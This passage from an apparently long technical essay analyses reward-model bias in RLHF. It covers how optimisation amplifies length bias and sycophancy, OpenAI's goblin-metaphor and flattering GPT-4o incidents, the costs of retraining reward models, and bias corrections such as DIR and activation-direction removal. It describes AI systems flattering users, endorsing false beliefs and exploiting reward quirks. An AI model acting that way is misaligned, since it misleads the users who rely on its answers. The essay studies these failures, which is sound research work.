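The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the long answer when the bonus is 0.2.

| Share of long answers at the start | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
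|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 36% |

When β is low, even an answer style that was rare at the start can become common.

The bonus changes which answer scores higher only when the two are close in other respects. If the short answer is better by 0.3 on substance, it still leads by 0.1 after the bonus and gets 88% of the probability at a β of 0.05. If it is better by only 0.1, it would get 88% without the bonus, but with the bonus the long answer gets 88% instead.

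Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect without any β. If half of the policy's answers are long and all are otherwise equal, the highest-scoring of six is long unless all six are short, which happens once in 64 times. The selected answer is therefore again long 98% of the time. A bonus of 0.001 would have the same effect as one of 0.2, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

These figures are for answers that are equal apart from one feature, which is rare in practice. Bharadwaj and colleagues found 54.4% for jargon, close to the 55% assumed here, but their pairs also differed in other ways, so their figure doesn't translate directly into a bonus of that size.

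### When optimisation increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general condition. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Take all the answers that the starting policy might give to such a prompt. Optimisation makes agreement more frequent exactly when, among those answers, agreement has a positive covariance with exp(r / β), the factor by which the optimal policy reweights them. (In their own notation β is the reciprocal of the penalty weight.)

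Since an answer either agrees or doesn't, the condition takes a simpler form. Let p be the share of agreeing answers at the start, m1 the average of exp(r / β) over those answers, and m0 the average over the others. Then

change in the share of agreeing answers = p × (1 − p) × (m1 − m0) / Z, with Z = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0.

The length example fits the same formula, with long answers in place of agreeing ones. With p = 0.5, m1 = 54.6 and m0 = 1, the share of long answers rises by 48 percentage points, from 50% to 98%.

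According to Shapira and colleagues, the factor p × (1 − p) means that a starting policy that is sure of its facts, and so almost never agrees with a false belief, is practically safe from this effect. That holds when optimisation is weak, but under strong optimisation m1 can be large enough to outweigh the small factor. In the bottom row of the table, the rate of agreement with a false belief rises from 1% to 36%.

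When β is high, so that optimisation is weak, whether training makes a policy agree more or less often depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When β is low, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers have −0.2 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, has +0.5. The average reward for agreeing is then −0.13. If a policy agrees half the time before training, it agrees about 47% of the time after training with β at 1. With β at 0.05, it almost always gives the charming agreeing answer. A developer who tested only the average reward, or only a lightly trained policy, would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

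Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap in average reward to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can produce it. Their measure is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses the agreeing answer, averaged over these comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly and the data are unlimited, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive.

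Annotators can choose the agreeing answer more than half the time even when the average log-odds are against it. If they choose it 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds are −0.09, because the one lopsided comparison outweighs the nine mild ones. Annotators who firmly reject the most blatant flattery can therefore offset a mild general preference for agreement.

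Shapira and colleagues suggest that an annotator may favour agreement because a supportive answer feels kinder or because the annotator shares the user's mistake. The second reason should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. They conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophantic policies than labels from independent annotators, but they do not test this.

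Their experiments concern the later part of the chain, from reward to behaviour. They took factual questions from existing tests and added a false suggestion from the user, either a tentative guess at the answer or a challenge to an answer already given. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, half with instructions to agree with the user and half with instructions to correct the user. They then scored all the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers had the higher average on the rest.

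They next tested whether that gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a different policy. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had scored higher. The policy was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

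The mathematics nearly guarantees the best-of-N result, because the same reward model defined the two groups and picked the answers. The result still shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. Shapira and colleagues did not examine the labels behind these reward models, so the result doesn't establish where the gap came from. They rely on their theory to link it to annotators, along with earlier research by others, which found that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs even after allowing for truthfulness.

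They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops optimisation from increasing agreement, which is a penalty on agreeing answers of β × log(m1 / m0), or zero if that is negative. In the length example the penalty is 0.05 × log(54.6) = 0.2, which exactly cancels the bonus. They have not tried the penalty in training. It would require a reliable automatic way to detect that an answer endorses a false belief, which is difficult when the endorsement is only implied.

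### A reward for one personality that spread

Developers of commercial chatbots rarely publish accounts of how their rewards go wrong, but OpenAI has published two. The more detailed one, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), describes a habit OpenAI's models had developed of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

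The clue came from a setting that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. One personality, Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language, which would have caused some of the difference even without a fault in the reward.

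OpenAI then compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A playful metaphor meets the criterion for a playful personality, but the criterion didn't require goblins, so the word is a spurious feature.

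OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. OpenAI says the habit spread because reinforcement learning doesn't confine a learned habit to the conditions that earned the reward, and because the company reused some of the model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

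OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it used creature words even more often, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to an instruction discouraging these words in Codex, its coding tool.

The case suggests that giving each task its own reward may not solve the problem of differing criteria. OpenAI used the reward for only one personality, but a single policy served every personality, so the bias reached users who had never chosen that one. OpenAI does not say how it built the reward. It may have trained a reward model on human comparisons or had a language model grade answers against the personality's description, so the case is evidence about biased rewards in general, not about preference datasets in particular.

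### The flattering GPT-4o update

The earlier case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had concentrated too much on short-term feedback.

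OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company combines several reward signals in training and weighs considerations such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including better use of the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data, had together weakened a "primary reward signal" that limited sycophancy. The post does not describe the primary signal.

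Changing the weight of one reward signal can change which answer a policy favors. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.2 above. The flattering answer's combined score is then 0.1 below the frank one's. If β is 0.05 and the starting policy gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the flattering answer 12% of the time. If the developer halves the weight of the primary signal, the flattering answer scores 0.05 above the frank one, and the optimal policy gives it 73% of the time. Neither signal has changed, and each might look reasonable when tested separately.

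Unlike the comparisons in a preference dataset, thumbs-up data come from a user who rates one answer at a time and who also wrote the prompt. OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and Shapira and colleagues would expect the most sycophancy under these conditions. The episode is consistent with their conjecture but can't confirm it, because so much else changed in the same update.

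OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. Before the release, the company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process didn't test specifically for sycophancy, and the company released the model because the user data showed that people liked it.

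## Why a new task may need a new reward model, and what that costs

The thumbs signal misled OpenAI, by the company's own standard, but a reward model without that fault can still be wrong for a new task. For this reason, Yu and colleagues claim in premises 3 to 5 that each task needs its own comparisons and reward model, and that this costs too much. The evidence supports a weaker version, in which a reward model usually loses some of its accuracy on a new task, but rarely all of it, and the cost depends mostly on how many judgements a developer buys and how often.

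### Three changes that put a reward model out of date

The criterion for a good answer can change while the questions stay the same. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early study of reward models for separate domains, gives the example of someone asking which films are the most valuable. That person may want an analysis of acting and cinematography at a film seminar, but may want to know the films' commercial value at a business meeting.

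The prompts can change while the criterion stays the same. If a phone maker's chatbot starts answering questions about bills as well as batteries, the company still wants brief, correct replies, but its reward model has never been tested on replies about bills.

The policy can also change during training and may start to write answers unlike any in the preference dataset, even though users' questions and preferences stay the same.

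Each change calls for different new data.

| What changes | What the developer can keep | What the developer must collect |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Prompts and answers | New judgements of the old pairs |
| Prompts | Guidelines and old comparisons | New prompts, answers and judgements |
| Policy | Guidelines, prompts and old comparisons | New answers to the old prompts, and judgements of them |

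Only a change of criterion makes the old labels wrong. In the other two cases, the labels are still correct but no longer cover everything the reward model has to score. Premise 4 is only about changes of criterion, although developers often retrain because the policy has changed.

### When the criterion changes

In early work at Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained some reward models only on comparisons of helpfulness and others only on comparisons of harmlessness. Each kind did much worse than chance on the other criterion, which means it tended to prefer the worse answer. Ranking answers at random would therefore be better than reusing either kind of model for the other criterion.

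However, a single reward model trained on both sets of comparisons learned both criteria, since the prompt usually shows which one applies. Larger models did better on both at once and were less affected by the ratio of the two sets. When Bai and colleagues also added comparisons of summaries, accuracy did not fall on the summaries or on the original data. One reward model can therefore sometimes cover two criteria, though this one needed a set of comparisons for each.

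In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the prompt contains no such clue. They had ChatGPT answer about 13,000 questions in four roles: an experienced researcher, a corporate manager, a witty talk-show host and a poet. They labelled the researcher's answer as better for the academic domain, the manager's for the business domain, and so on, which produced 52,000 comparisons without human judges. No single reward model could be right in all four domains, because the researcher's answer wins in one and loses in the others.

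They therefore trained a separate reward model for each domain. Average accuracy on held-out comparisons was 77.89% when they started from LLaMA, an ordinary language model, and 83.07% when they first trained LLaMA on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and then on the domain's own. Accuracy improved in every domain, from 73.87% to 80.94% for the academic one and from 85.27% to 88.29% for entertainment. Adding two other general datasets to the first stage lowered the average slightly, to 82.16%.

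This simulation was easy in one respect, because the role alone determined the label. A reward model could succeed by recognising a poet's phrasing, without judging whether the answer was good, whereas real specialists also disagree about content. The result still counts against a strict reading of premise 4, because general comparisons provide a useful start even if a new criterion also needs new ones.

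### When the prompt implies the criterion

The way people phrase a request often shows what they want. If reward models could use such hints, they could adapt to many new criteria without retraining. The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tests how well current reward models do so.

They started with 3,371 prompts from existing tests of chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four answers to each, all in different styles. A style combines settings on five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each scale has five levels, and any two styles for the same prompt had to differ by at least eight levels in total.

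A language model then took all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be the best choice. In one set, which defines armed robbery, the terse, formal answer goes with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and the long, casual one with a request from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt has two paraphrases to test whether the wording matters. After quality checks, 1,097 instances remained, with 4,388 answers and 13,164 prompts. Two language models did most of the checking, a third settled their disagreements, and people inspected a random fifth of the instances.

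Under this design, a reward model gains no advantage from a general idea of a good answer. Suppose it ignored the prompt and always ranked the four answers in the same order. Its top answer would be right for one prompt in four, so it would choose the best of four 25% of the time, the same as random guessing. In pairwise comparisons with the other three answers, the right answer would win three times when ranked first, twice when second, once when third and never when last. That makes six correct out of twelve, or 50%, which is also the same as random guessing.

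Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting each way of getting a score from the same language model as a separate reward model. The table shows three of them and the two baselines. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt produce exactly the same ranking.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model, 8 billion parameters | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
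| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, giving a yes-or-no verdict | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Fixed ranking that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The best pairwise score is 69.97%, and the best score for choosing among four answers is 49.27%. They come from different models, but the two models are almost level on both measures. Zhou and Li say both figures leave considerable room for improvement. The low best-of-four score reflects the same weakness as the pairwise score, because picking the right answer from four requires winning three comparisons. A model that won each independently 70% of the time would win all three only 34% of the time. The actual figure is 49%, which means that errors cluster, with several on some prompts and none on others.

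Some of the weakest results may reflect the scoring method more than the model. When Llama-3.1-8B rated each answer from 1 to 10, it got only 30% of the comparisons right, far below chance. The benchmark counts a tie as a mistake, and whole-number ratings produce many ties.

Reward models adapt to a criterion that the prompt implies, but not reliably. Rewording a request without changing its meaning altered the best scalar model's ranking in 42% of cases. The model did worst on reasoning (65.85% of pairs) and best on safety (73.24%). Zhou and Li suggest that a mathematical derivation leaves less room for differences in style.

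A perfect score on RMGAP may be impossible, because language models decided which answer suited which prompt, and real users might sometimes disagree. The benchmark also covers only differences of style in English, and Zhou and Li did not test whether a better score leads to a better policy. Most importantly for premise 4, every prompt contains some hint of the criterion. The two products in the earlier example receive the same battery question with no such hint, so even a perfect score on RMGAP would not help there.

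### When several things change at once

In practice, the prompts, answers and judges usually all change when a reward model moves to a new task. Le, Cao and colleagues measured the effect in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), using six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained reward models on one dataset and tested them, without further training, on the others of the same kind.

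Le and colleagues mainly studied "weak-to-strong" learning, in which a small model labels the comparisons that train a larger one. Researchers use this setup to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues also trained large models on the original labels for reference, and those results bear directly on premise 4. The table gives the accuracy of their Llama reward models on the helpfulness datasets.

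| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

In each column, the model trained on that dataset's own comparisons does best. The reward model trained on HelpSteer3 gets 61.0% of the Anthropic comparisons right, 11.6 points less than the model trained on them. On UltraFeedback, it is 3.8 points behind the model trained on that dataset.

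Across helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and two families of models, a reward model trained on another dataset was on average 5.22 points less accurate than one trained on the dataset being tested. The full results imply a loss of about 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. In four of the 24 cases, all on a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, the model trained on another dataset did better, so paying to train a new one would have reduced accuracy. For example, a Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF got 89.3% of that dataset's test comparisons right, while one trained on a dataset called RAIL got 96.5%, even though RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs.

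Using labels from a small model added little to the shortfall. Ordinary weak-to-strong training fell short by 6.37 points on average, and 5.22 of those points would have remained with the original labels. Individual cases could be much worse. A Llama model trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset's own test but 54.4% on Anthropic's, barely above chance.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset distorts the language model's existing general knowledge. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the reward model when its internal representation of an answer drifts from that of the original language model. It raised the 54.4% figure to 61.2%, about level with training on the original labels, and cut the average shortfall to 5.45 points. Almost all of the remaining shortfall came from the difficulty of moving between datasets.

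The paper notes that its datasets differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which difference causes the loss. The chosen answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Several annotators graded each HelpSteer3 pair, Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two answers, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from ratings by GPT-4. A reward model may therefore do badly on a new dataset because the prompts or answers are unfamiliar, or because the judges used a different criterion.

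To tell these causes apart, a developer can have the new task's judges relabel a few hundred of the old pairs, which costs less than retraining. If the judges mostly agree with the old labels, the criterion has probably not changed much, and the problem lies in the new prompts or answers. If they often disagree, adding more comparisons labeled by the old criterion will not help.

### When the policy changes

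A product may need new comparisons even if its users and criterion never change, because training changes the policy's answers. Suppose the answers in the original dataset are mostly mediocre, and annotators mainly choose between sound and unsound advice. Once the policy has learned to give sound advice, the reward model has to distinguish good answers from excellent ones, but its training data contains few of either.

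Bai and colleagues dealt with this by collecting comparisons continuously. They updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week, then had crowdworkers converse with the new policies and compare their answers. These later rounds supplied more of the high-quality answers that the first dataset lacked. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policies to ones trained on a fixed dataset, and a controlled comparison using equal amounts of data supported the same conclusion.

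In a separate experiment without new data, Bai and colleagues split a fixed dataset in half and trained a reward model on each part. They optimised a policy against one reward model and used the other to check the results. The two models' scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from that model's quirks. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem, so a developer may be able to postpone collecting new comparisons by training a larger one.

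Lambert says preference data works best when the answers come from the current policy or a closely related model, because different models write differently. He points to Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, which went through 14 stages of data collection. He also notes that the need for such data is poorly documented, so there is no reliable rule for how often to collect it.

A fixed reward model is less risky when a strong penalty for drift keeps the policy from changing much, or when best-of-N sampling leaves it unchanged. A developer who trains a policy only once may never need a second round of comparisons.

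### What goes into the price of a comparison

According to Lambert, the buyer and the data company have to agree on long guidelines covering priorities and unusual cases before anyone compares two answers. Buyers may have to book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks in advance. The company then delivers comparisons in weekly batches, and buyers usually discard more of the early comparisons because the instructions still need adjusting. In Lambert's example, a small contract lasts six weeks and costs about $500,000.

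Checking annotators requires extra judgements. One method is to include "golden questions", which are comparisons with a known answer. In an experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), researchers recruited 90 people through the online platform Prolific and used seven ordinary comparisons and two golden ones. At that ratio, two in every nine judgements produce no new data. The researchers chose the golden questions from pairs on which an existing reward model was more than 99.99% confident. That works for a familiar criterion, but a developer with a new criterion has no suitable reward model yet and would have to write the questions by hand.

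Agreement between annotators is another check. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark in which people write their own criteria, three doctoral students independently labelled each pair. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because the preferences conflicted. Discarding conflicts makes a dataset cleaner, but it also removes pairs on which people honestly disagree.

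*Cheems* (2025), a project on reward models for Chinese, used a stricter process. Two annotators annotated each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed their differences, and the hardest cases went through two other teams to the algorithm's developers.

Even careful buyers can't assume that human data is good. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained policies on several public datasets and found that one widely used set of human comparisons gave much worse results than another. Removing duplicates and restricting the subject matter did not close the gap.

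Banerjee and colleagues also give one of the few published cost estimates. A 2022 Anthropic project, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, paid them at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 each. The figure covers only labour, not project management or the data company's profit. It also includes the time workers spent writing to the chatbot, so a second opinion on an existing pair might cost less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts its own cost lower, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

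Prices for experts are harder to find, but working time gives a rough guide. The 29 annotators for *Cheems*, all with bachelor's degrees, each compared about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, or about 12 minutes per set. Each set contains three pairs, so a pair takes about 4 minutes. At $20 an hour, a judgement costs $1.33, close to Banerjee and colleagues' figure. A judgement would cost $4 from a specialist paid $60 an hour and $10 from one paid $150. All three wages are assumptions, and specialists may well need longer than 4 minutes.

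### A budget for twenty tasks

Suppose a company has 20 tasks and wants 10,000 pairs for each, with three judgements per pair. At $1.30 per judgement, one round of labelling costs

20 × 10,000 × 3 × $1.30 = $780,000.

Ten thousand pairs is a modest number compared with the six datasets that Le and colleagues used, which have between 7,862 and 115,396 training pairs. Much smaller sets can do harm, at least when developers train a policy on them directly. Banerjee and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way on human comparisons of summaries. A language-model judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, but only 20% of the time after training on 230 comparisons. It took about 6,000 comparisons to return to the original level. Two other models, which could hardly summarise before training, improved very little with fewer than 1,000 comparisons.

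Training labels are only part of the cost. The next table adds the cost of replacing the 15% of pairs that *Omni-Reward* lost to conflicting preferences, including golden questions at a rate of two in nine, and labeling 1,000 more pairs per task to test the finished reward model. It also includes an assumed $5,000 per task for writing the guidelines.

Computing time costs little by comparison. Le and colleagues used about 2,400 GPU-hours for their whole project. Their main results alone took 216 training runs, so each of those runs averaged at most about 11 GPU-hours. They also report that one representative run took less than four minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the total. The budget allows for ten runs per task at 11 GPU-hours each, which comes to about $220 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

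| Item | Cost for 20 tasks |
|---|---|
| Judgements of training pairs | $780,000 |
| Replacing pairs with conflicting judgements | $138,000 |
| Golden questions | $262,000 |
| Judgements of test pairs | $78,000 |
| Guidelines | $100,000 |
| Training the reward models | $4,000 |
| Total | $1,362,000 |

Human judgements account for 92% of the total cost, while training the reward models accounts for 0.3%. A cheaper training method would therefore save almost nothing, whereas using two judgements per pair instead of three would cut $260,000 from the first line alone. The total excludes the cost of training the policies, which the developer would also have to pay.

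The main line is a product of four numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles it, but some can grow much more than others. Few developers would want more than five judgements per pair, and five would raise the line to $1.3 million. Hiring specialists at $10 per judgement would raise it to $6 million. If the company instead signed a separate contract of the size Lambert describes for each task, it would pay $10 million, although he does not say how many comparisons such a contract includes.

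Repeated labeling can cost as much as expert labeling. Collecting a full set of training labels 14 times, once for each stage of Llama 2's data collection, would cost $10.9 million. A developer could spend less by adding to the old comparisons instead of replacing them. If each update needed 2,000 new pairs per task, it would cost $156,000. Five updates would then cost as much as the original dataset, and weekly updates for a year would cost $8.1 million.

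A company may also run out of time before it runs out of money. At the *Cheems* pace, the 29 annotators would make about 3,500 judgements a day, so the 600,000 in the first line would take them more than eight months of working days. By then, the company might no longer use the policy that produced the first answers they judged.

### When retraining is worth its price

The total is about $68,000 per task. Whether that is a good investment depends on how much better the new reward model would be and how many answers it would affect.

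Le and colleagues provide a rough measure of the benefit of training on a dataset's own comparisons. They had Llama reward models choose the best of four answers to prompts from UltraFeedback. With ANCHOR, a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 chose the top-rated answer 48.9% of the time, and one trained on UltraFeedback chose it 55.5% of the time, a gain of 6.6 percentage points.

If a product used best-of-four sampling for a million answers, the same improvement would affect 66,000 of them and cost about $1 per affected answer. For an internal tool with 10,000 answers, it would affect 660 and cost more than $100 per affected answer. The benefit might be smaller than this implies, since the second-best answer is often nearly as good as the best. It could be larger when the criterion reverses, as it does between helpfulness and harmlessness.

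Before paying the full cost, a developer can test how well its existing reward model works on the new task. For $1,560, the developer could get three judgements on each of 400 pairs from that task and see how often the model agrees with the majority. This would measure the model's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. If the accuracy is close to the model's accuracy on its original task, there is little reason to retrain. If it is below 50%, as it was when Bai and colleagues tested their models on the opposite criterion, even a small dataset may be worth buying.

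The check may also show that some of the 20 tasks share a criterion. If the tasks fall into four groups with one criterion each, four datasets of 10,000 pairs would cost $156,000 in training labels instead of $780,000, although each dataset would have to include prompts from every task in its group. Premise 5 is most convincing for a company that has many low-traffic tasks with conflicting criteria, or one whose policy changes every few weeks. A company with one heavily used product and a stable criterion can probably afford its own reward model.

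## Correcting a biased reward model without new human comparisons

When a new reward model would cost too much for a task, a developer may try to correct the old one. The correction can change the training data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did by retraining on rewritten pairs. It can also change the loss used in training, the activations of a finished reward model (the numbers it computes on the way from text to score), or the score itself. In each case the developer has to name the unwanted feature but doesn't need people to compare new answers.

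### Changing the training loss

One way to remove length bias from a reward model is to penalise the correlation between reward and length during training. But correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to a 100-word answer, 1 to a 200-word answer and 0 to a 300-word answer. The correlation between length and reward is then zero, even though length determines the reward.

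Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use mutual information instead. This measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of the relationship, and it is zero only when the two are independent. Their method, DIR, trains the reward model to maximise

I(predicted choice; prompt and answers) − λ × I(predicted choice; attribute).

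Here, I stands for mutual information, the attribute is a property of the pair (such as which answer is longer), and λ sets the weight of the correction.

Neither term can be computed exactly for a language model, so DIR uses bounds. Minimising the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound on the first term. For the second, Li and colleagues add a small network that predicts the attribute from the reward model's activations for both answers. The estimate is the average log-probability the network gives to each pair's own attribute, minus the average it gives to the attributes of all pairs in the batch. If the first answer is longer in half the pairs, the estimate is 1.1 when the network always gives the right label a probability of 90%, and zero when it can do no better than 50%.

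Each training step first improves the network's guesses, then adjusts the reward model so that guessing becomes harder while its scores still predict the annotators' choices. The score depends on the text only through the activations, so it can't contain more information about length than they do.

Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, sycophancy and formatting biases. They report that it reduced all three and outperformed earlier corrections in tests of both reward models and the policies trained with them.

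Removing all information about length makes a reward model less accurate when length and quality are correlated. Suppose the annotators chose the longer answer in 65% of pairs and had good reasons for every choice. A reward model whose choices are independent of length picks the longer answer in 50% of pairs, so it must get at least 15% of them wrong. The developer therefore has to choose a λ that balances reducing bias against preserving accuracy. DIR also requires the original comparisons and a new training run, and a developer who downloaded someone else's reward model may not have the comparisons.

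### Removing a direction from the activations

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) corrected finished reward models without retraining them. They tested five openly available models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and a fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older, much weaker model built on the language model DeBERTa.

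Just before the final layer computes the score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, h. To find the part of h that encodes length, Fein and colleagues collect answers that differ mainly in length, average h over the long ones, and subtract the average over the short ones. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p, which they call a probe. They then replace h with

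h − α (p · h) p,

where p · h is how far h extends along the direction and α is the strength of the correction, usually 1.

Suppose h had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 2) for long answers and (0, −2) for short ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). An answer with h = (5, 5) extends 7 units in that direction, and removing them leaves (0.8, −0.6). If the final layer is linear, this is the same as subtracting from the reward the amount of the feature in the answer, multiplied by the weight the layer gives it.

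For the length test, Fein and colleagues used grade-school maths problems, because a solution can be made longer and still be correct. They had a language model solve each problem many times, then kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

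| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias towards long answers. It is no better than chance when the two solutions have similar lengths, so its 83.7% accuracy is not evidence of skill at maths, and the correction removes this apparent skill. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Padding the correct solution lowers the Allen Institute model's accuracy by 25 points, to little better than chance. The developers of these four models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts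 can overshoot. A judge may reasonably dislike padding, but a reward model shouldn't prefer a wrong solution because the correct one is padded.

The correction recovered most of the loss for three of the newer models, but the gain for the Llama-based Skywork model was not statistically significant. Accuracy on the short solutions changed by less than a point for all four.

It is less clear whether these models are biased against length in general. Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, all four still tended to score longer answers higher, and the correction slightly strengthened this tendency. Fein and colleagues interpret the increase as undoing an overcorrection, but it could also mean that a direction found on maths solutions adds an unwanted preference for length on other tasks. For best-of-N selection on the open-ended prompts of AlpacaEval, a chatbot test, they built a new probe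 instead of reusing the one from maths.

### Hedged answers

The same five reward models penalise answers that express doubt. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions from four tests of reasoning and knowledge. They argue that a reward model with some ability on a task should rank plain correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers.

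All five models scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones in most tests. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to sound certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

Removing the direction for hedging reduced the average loss to nearly zero. On multiple-choice maths questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one 26.5% of the time before the correction and 68.1% after it. However, when the model could identify the correct answer, it had always scored the plain version above the hedged one, and after the correction it did so only 59.9% of the time. Best-of-N sampling with the corrected model would therefore sometimes pick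 a needlessly hesitant reply.

A related experiment shows the risk of removing too much. Fein and colleagues appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether the reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer itself. For one Skywork model, fully removing the directions for these labels raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing them at one and a half times full strength reduced it to almost zero. For another, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. In that model, the unwanted preference for confidence and the useful knowledge seem to have shared directions.

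Fein and colleagues also corrected a preference for answers in certain positions in a list, with mixed success. Applying the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In their statistical test, they treated any loss under 5 points as acceptable, which is lenient because 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard. In a more practical test, best-of-64 selection on maths problems, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

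### Sycophancy and model style

The method fails for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy by adding a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is 12". On questions the reward models otherwise got right, the models favoured a wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time.

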